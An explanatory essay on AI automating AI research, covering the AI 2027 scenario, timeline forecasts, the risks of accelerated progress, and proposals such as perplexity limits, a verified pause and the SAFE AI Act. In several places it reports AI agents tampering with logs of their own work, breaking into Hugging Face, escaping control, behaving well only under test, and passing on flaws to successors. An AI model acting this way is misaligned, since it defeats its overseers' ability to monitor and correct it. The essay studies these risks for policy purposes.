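The 18-month figure depends on very uncertain estimates of the returns to research, and on nothing else slowing progress. The workforce could grow much sooner. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that automation would expand each leading company's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. By comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

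Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, co-wrote the paper with OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and others. So some of the people warning about this scenario work for companies that are trying to automate AI research.

### *AI 2027* as a forecast

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates much of its coding in early 2026. China responds by combining its AI projects and making compute a priority. During 2027, OpenBrain's AI overtakes the best human programmers, then the best AI researchers, and soon becomes superintelligent.

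The story splits into two endings when OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced AI is misaligned. In one, the company keeps racing, the AI builds a successor that serves the AI's own goals, and AI eventually takes over and kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and switches to AI it can monitor, and people survive.

Not all the authors expected this in 2027. Lifland's median date for a superhuman programmer was 2030. Around the start of 2026, the group pushed its forecasts back to the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote that their timelines had been longer than 2027 from the beginning and were now "a bit longer still", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

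The forecasts soon changed direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's forecasts shortened slightly again in the summer.

That summer's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also compares the scenario with events, and finds that AI has progressed roughly 70–90% as fast as in the story. The prediction that AI would automate much of the coding by early 2026 was very accurate. The prediction that China's government would combine the country's AI projects was wrong, as there was no sign that it had. The scenario also overestimated how well AI companies would protect themselves against hackers and how much the public would care about AI. Forecasters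 who grade themselves can be too generous, and the result depends on which measures they include. But the scenario was much closer to events than most people would have expected in 2025.

The new forecasts rely mainly on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes programmers at leading companies 2 times as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers when they would be about 20 times as fast. Going from 2 to 20 means the speedup minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

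The starting value matters a lot. If programmers are already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, the same calculation gives about 13 months. If they are only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it gives almost four years. All these forecasts also assume that AI companies go as fast as they technically can, and that neither the companies nor governments decide to slow down.

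The group has also become less confident that superintelligence would follow almost immediately. Its earlier model left out the time needed to train a new AI system before new algorithms could take effect. Including that time makes very fast acceleration less likely, which is consistent with Ord's argument about generation time.

### How speed could lead to harm

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists four ways in which faster AI progress could be dangerous. None of them requires singular growth, because even a steady tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into each year. The table shows how far AI would advance at that rate during some ordinary delays.

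| Delay | AI progress at the old pace | AI progress at ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| One month to investigate an incident | 1 month | 10 months |
| Three months between new models | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Six months for a rival to catch up | 6 months | 5 years |
| Two years to pass a law | 2 years | 20 years |

At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the figures in the last column would be a fifth as large.

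#### Safety work and institutions fall behind

Ord expects AI to speed up the development of new capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, careful decision-making inside companies, or society's understanding and response. This would widen the gap between capability and control even if everyone involved worked harder.

Chan and colleagues compare computer security with biology. In computer security, AI can help both attackers and defenders, so the two might keep pace. In biology, AI could design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer the vaccine. The order of discoveries also matters, because AI that can help design a virus might arrive before companies know how to prevent its misuse.

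Computer security may be less balanced than this comparison suggests. Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could patch them, even though most of the work was digital.

#### A flaw passes to later models

An AI that helps build its successor can influence it through the training data, practice tasks and scores. A flaw in the first model might therefore reappear in the second, which then helps build the third. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice the flaw and may lose the expertise to fix it.

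Clark (2026) calculates in *Import AI 455* that if a method for aligning AI is 99.9% accurate and its errors compound, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors. If people corrected nine out of ten errors in each generation, accuracy would still be 95% after 500 generations. At one generation a month, 500 generations would take more than 40 years.

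The main danger is probably that one error can make others more likely. If a flaw makes a model worse at finding flaws, or more likely to hide them, the next generation will have more flaws and catch fewer of them.

A model could also pass on a flaw deliberately. Ord points out that a single misaligned AI might be able to corrupt all the AIs that come after it. It would have to solve its own alignment problem, because its successors might not share its goals either. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses whether an AI could solve this problem. If it couldn't, a misaligned AI might have reason to avoid building a more capable successor, but this would be a poor safeguard.

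#### Larger jumps leave less to learn from

People often learn how to make a technology safer from accidents that do limited damage, such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work, but investigators could still reconstruct much of what had happened. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable agents might keep running outside the company's systems and be very hard to remove.

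Suppose one generation of agents tries to escape and fails, the next escapes briefly, and the one after that escapes for good. Companies that build all three get two warnings before the permanent escape, but they get none if progress between models is so fast that they skip the first two.

A company could make faster progress without taking larger steps if it built and tested new models more often, each only slightly better than the last. But it would then have less time to study each model before the next one arrived. Keeping both the small steps and the time to study each model would require slower progress.

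#### A small lead becomes decisive

Suppose two companies are six months apart, and progress becomes ten times as fast once a company's AI reaches a certain level. The leader has six months at the faster pace before its rival reaches that level. By then, the leader is ahead by five years of progress at the old pace.

The lead grows only because the rival speeds up later. If the rival bought or stole the same AI and both companies sped up on the same day, the leader would be ahead by only six months of progress at the old pace, which the rival could make in less than three weeks at the new pace. A company that wants to turn a small lead into a large one therefore has a strong reason to keep its best AI to itself.

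Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a state turning a small advantage in military research into an overwhelming one could lead its rivals to attack or threaten to attack first. Within a country, people with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key officials. A government that automated enough of its work would also need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or keep power.

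The spread of AI could prevent some of this. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an estimate that Chinese models are only about four months behind the best American ones, but suggests that the true gap is larger. Some advances could also favour defenders and make conflict less likely. But a close race also gives companies that fear falling behind a reason to skip the safety checks that would slow them down.

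### The benefits of faster progress

Faster AI progress could also do enormous good. Chan and colleagues think it might bring medical cures and other technologies, such as large-scale manufacturing that builds materials atom by atom, years or decades sooner. Anthropic hopes that AI will help run more productive clinical trials and that robotics will advance quickly soon after AI research does.

If a treatment arrives in 2035 instead of 2045, everyone who would have died of the disease in those ten years has a chance to live. Slowing AI down would therefore do real harm, partly to people who are already ill. This is the best argument for accepting some of the risk, although it is weaker if slower development would delay the treatments only a little.

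Amdahl's law limits these gains too. If a drug takes five years to discover and ten years to test in patients, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail in trials. But as Anthropic itself points out, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

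The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think delays like these will shape AI's effects much more than the speed of research will. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. It distinguishes four stages: the invention of new methods, the development of products, the decision to use those products, and the wider changes that make them productive. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the rest.

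*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) compares AI to the electrification of factories. Factory owners first tried to replace steam engines with electric power and leave everything else the same, which didn't work well. The large gains came after about 40 years, when they had reorganised factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan expects something similar with AI, because companies have to learn which tasks they can trust it with and then rearrange the work around it.

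In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to self-improving AI. It goes roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: AI's benefits and harms come from its deployment, not its development.
- Premise 2: People and institutions control how quickly and widely they deploy AI.
- Premise 3: Many limits on what AI can do are outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.
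- Conclusion: Even if AI improves itself, society will have many chances to shape the effects.

The third premise is the most convincing. A better AI still has to wait for a clinical trial, and no AI can predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too quickly. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, akiranin quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who expects energy supplies, the speed of robot manufacturing and the difficulty of changing institutions to slow any takeoff. Narayanan suggests that people are already close to the limit in a surprising number of tasks. This is hard to test, but AI found so much in mathematics in 2026 that people were clearly not close to the limit there.

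The first premise is weaker, because an AI company can use a model in its own laboratory to write training code or design experiments without anyone else adopting it. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore doesn't slow the loop much. Internal use can also cause harm directly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, and the customers and regulators who might have slowed a product's release had no chance to intervene.

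Narayanan partly accepts this. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's automation figures, he argues that handing tasks to AI is very different from automating a whole process, and that neither necessarily leads to faster progress. Software teams that let AI write nearly all their code still need engineers. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and thinks this human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control. But he also writes that people could lose that control if AI reaches full recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop.

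Narayanan's disagreement with *AI 2027* is narrower than it first appears. He says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think such a discontinuity is likely to come soon. If they are right about progress in the laboratory, slow adoption would still give most people more time before their jobs and daily lives changed. It would give much less protection against an AI that escaped, or a government that used AI to gain a decisive military lead.

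### Using AI to speed up safety research

AI could speed up safety research too. If two million AI systems were available to do research, 1% of them would make a safety team of 20,000, far larger than any today. Anthropic's agents have already beaten human researchers on one safety problem, at least in small experiments. If safety research sped up as much as the rest of AI research, it wouldn't have to fall behind.

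This would work best for problems with clear tests, such as finding security flaws in the software that contains an AI. Checking whether an AI has the right goals is much harder, because it might behave well only when it detects that people are testing it. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. An AI may also have to be very capable before it can solve the hardest alignment problems, and by then people would already need to know whether to trust it.

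A company also has to choose to use its AI labour for safety research when that labour could be developing its next product, and competition makes that choice harder. Even a perfect plan for aligning AI wouldn't help a parliament act faster or settle who should control the aligned AI. Faster safety research would therefore help most with technical flaws and least with the concentration of power.

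### Who expects what

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine worked in universities. The other five came from the rest of the industry and from non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

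The researchers' most common worry about unchecked acceleration, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk from AI worse. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in six.

Only two of these researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, such as limits on compute or data. Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while those in universities more often thought it would need major new ideas.

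Field and colleagues heard several explanations for this split, though none of them shows which side is right. People inside the companies see unreleased progress firsthand, and those who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join. The companies also need to impress investors. University researchers remember decades of failed promises about AI, and some fear that colleagues will think them eccentric if they discuss an intelligence explosion.

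The researchers also disagreed about whether the public would see the most capable systems. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies with AI that could speed up research to keep it for internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments. Those who expected secrecy mostly pointed to the competitive advantage of keeping such a system private.

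The study helps explain why researchers hold these views, but it can't show how common the views are. Only 14% of the 182 people invited took part. The interviewers found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven through published work on topics such as recursive self-improvement. People who think the subject is silly were probably less likely to accept. The interviews also predate most of the 2026 evidence on faster research and AI's success in mathematics.

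In May 2026, Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who helped write *When AI builds itself*, put the chance of AI R&D without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, meaning that a frontier model could train its own successor autonomously. His figure for 2027 was 30%. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said he expected the pace, if anything, to increase further.

Clark argues that most AI research is routine work. Researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and only occasionally need a radical new idea. AI is improving quickly at this routine work. On one test of whether an AI can reproduce published research, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On another, AI agents trained small models to perform better on a range of benchmarks. Those models scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human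 researchers.

The second result shows how far AI still had to go in spring 2026, even on small models. akiranin discusses a reply to Clark by Arun Rao, who argues that automating pieces of AI research is different from running the entire process. Rao cites a test in which models had to recreate large programs, and none fully recreated one. akiranin answers that AI has repeatedly failed new tests and then mastered them within months. That is a good reason not to rely on any single test, but it doesn't show that AI can combine the pieces of research into a whole.

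Clark gave a lower figure for 2027 because AI had not yet shown the creativity that he thinks some AI research needs. The mathematical results that followed weaken that reason, since some involved constructions that experts found completely new. But Clark's forecast is only about automation. He thinks an uncreative AI could still improve itself, though more slowly, so the forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, doubt that an explosion is close. They find that AI progress has sped up but each further gain costs more.

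Clark also says that if no AI can train its own successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent a way past it.

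## Proposals to measure, slow or stop it

Governments and companies can't wait until the end of 2028 to see whether Clark is right. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so people have to prepare rules in advance and put them into effect as evidence comes in. Illich wanted citizens to agree on limits for their tools, but most current proposals give that job to companies, auditors or regulators.

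| Proposal | What people would measure | What would trigger action | Who would decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to governments | AI's share of research, the pace of progress, spending | Nothing automatic | Governments | Companies produce the figures |
| Company thresholds | How much AI speeds up or automates research | A level the company sets in advance | The company | It judges itself |
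| Perplexity limits | How well a model predicts text | A model reaching an agreed limit | Not settled | Some kinds of progress don't count |
| Verified pause | Whether rivals have stopped | Conditions agreed in advance | Not settled | Developers can hide training runs |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities, or in inputs such as compute | A breach of the limits, or a dangerous model | US Commerce Department | Long delay, and it is only a draft |

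### Reporting how much of the research AI does

Governments learn little about how AI companies use AI in their own research. Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules either don't cover this use properly or don't specify which figures to report. They want companies to send standard reports to governments and outside auditors.

Some of the figures would help detect an intelligence explosion as it began, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms get more efficient. Others would help show how likely one is. The most useful of these is probably the split of research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers, because estimates of the loop's strength depend heavily on it and no AI company publishes it. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they decide to use an AI system more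 widely in their own research.

Generation times also belong on the list, because singular growth depends on them and shorter ones leave people less time to study each version. A company would have to report several, covering scaffold changes as well as new models, because the time between large models could stay the same while the changes in between sped up.

Companies would be reporting on themselves, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research, for example, relies on Claude's own ratings. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could place auditors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors at power plants. Outsiders could also test a model before a company uses it internally. That would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test.

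METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a voluntary version of this, in which Anthropic could decline requests and redact the results. A government auditor could have a legal right to see everything without publishing it, which would protect trade secrets and still let someone outside the company check the evidence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That is a start, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to give it bad news.

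### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reaches the upper one if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At the upper threshold, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

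The first threshold in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a substantial acceleration of AI progress over historical rates, which the framework does not quantify. The second is an AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

These policies would treat the same facts differently. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That speedup is roughly at Anthropic's threshold, well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold, and arguably past the first of Google DeepMind's thresholds.

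It is also hard to tell when a company has crossed such a line. Even METR, with its unusually good access, could only guess how much of Anthropic's speedup was due to AI. A speedup can't be measured until a company has been moving faster for some time. And the company itself makes the final judgement, even though an honest answer could oblige it to slow down.

### Limits measured by perplexity

To agree on a limit, companies need a measure that works for all of them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen.

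A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The test looks only at p, the probability the model gave to the token that did come next:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

The average in the exponent is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. If a model gives the right token a probability of ¼ every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the right token a probability of ½ has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

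*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and warns that companies may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. They would have to define "well enough" by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

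OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman made a broader version of the proposal eight days later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

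One advantage of a limit on perplexity is that it applies whether people or AI did the research. Checking whether a model has reached the limit doesn't require settling how much of a company's progress is due to AI, which the company could argue about for months.

A limit would have to come soon to be useful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models that the company tested on its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI eleven months at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

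#### Comparing companies

Perplexity also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of ¼, its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing perplexities directly would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit.

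This is fairly easy to fix by measuring loss per character instead, on the same text for everyone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily put together a suitable set of texts.

#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes three drawbacks he sees in using it as a limit.

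The most important problem with a perplexity limit is that perplexity does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet scores only 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

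Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this trick at once but might miss subtler ones, and it could be unclear whether some changes were tricks at all. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at a time, and that could also change its perplexity.

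The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned AI. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that companies could also use the time to find better training methods.

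Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would close the largest gap but bring back the problem of deciding how much of the progress is due to AI.

#### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best ones (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. At Anthropic, that would return it to roughly what it was before October 2025. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies under a limit would have more reason to improve everything it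 doesn't cover.

A limit could also store up progress for later. If it lasted a year, researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use in full. When the limit ended, a company could apply them all in one training run and make a year's progress in three months. A thief or a less careful rival might use these methods sooner. Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an overhang, and would prefer a limit that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

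Larsen and colleagues think current pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal to limit one kind of training, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it, a condition Pachocki's version doesn't mention. The delay has value even if some of the lost progress is made up later, and companies could limit other kinds of training once a first standard existed. This seems right as long as the first limit doesn't become an excuse to ignore those other kinds.

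### A verified pause

Anthropic wants the world to have the option of pausing frontier AI development altogether. In *When AI builds itself*, it says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. A meaningful pause would have to meet several conditions:

- Several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
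- Each of them can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement says what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic doesn't say what the trigger should be or who should judge. Verification may be the hardest part, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Satellites can photograph both silos and data centres, but a silo has only one use, while a photograph of a data centre won't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers would also be strongly tempted to cheat, since one that secretly continued could end up in the lead.

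Countries have solved hard verification problems before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. But Anthropic points out that such arrangements took decades to build, and thinks there won't be that much time for AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools now, along with ways to pause particular AI research jobs inside a data centre.

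Inspectors could track AI chips and enforce a cap on the computation used in any one training run. The cap would weaken every year as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run just under the cap would achieve three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two. Small experiments are also much easier to hide than large training runs, and a software intelligence explosion doesn't need new chips. A pause that covered only large training runs would therefore leave much of the self-improvement loop running.

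### The SAFE AI Act

A law could impose limits without companies' agreement. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by US Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement.

The draft would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit the inputs to development, which might include compute. It could also require companies to keep a specified level of "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

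Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

As of early December 2026, the draft is a long way from becoming law. It has one Republican backer, Maloy, and competes with two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

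If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once. Chan and colleagues think progress might become ten times as fast about 18 months after full automation. The emergency power could therefore matter more than the permanent rules, at least at first.

CAISI would also have to choose a measure of capability. A limit based on an index score would depend on how the index scored hard tasks, and a company could train its models to score below their real ability. Limits on compute are easier to check but don't capture gains from better algorithms. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except one it favoured.

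AI companies will try to influence whatever Congress passes. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He considers it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, and thinks it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Such a bill would fit poorly with Anthropic's stated wish for an option to pause.

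### If only the careful slow down

The main objection to slowing down is that whoever does it alone loses the lead to someone less careful. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would only change who was in front, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

However, a developer with a lead, unlike one that is level with its rival, can slow down for a while without falling behind. Suppose a company is six months ahead and slows to half its rival's pace. The rival gains half a month every month, so the company stays in front for a year. A lead of four months, which is one estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models, would give it eight months. That is enough time to investigate a serious incident, but probably not to negotiate a treaty.

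The leader's work also helps its rivals, as in Burtsev's example of two laboratories that learn from each other, so if the leader slows down, its rivals probably will too, at least a little. The effect would be weaker if the leader already keeps most of its methods secret.

A developer can also promise, as Anthropic does, to slow down only if the others do. The SAFE AI Act would have much the same effect among American companies by binding all of them at once. It wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so Chan and colleagues also want international agreements and ways to verify them.

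How much the objection matters depends partly on which danger is greater. Giving up the lead could be disastrous if the greater danger is a hostile government with far better AI than anyone else. But being first offers little protection against AI that nobody can control, and racing to stay first makes that danger worse. Better verification would help in both cases, because it would let the leader slow down without trusting its rivals.
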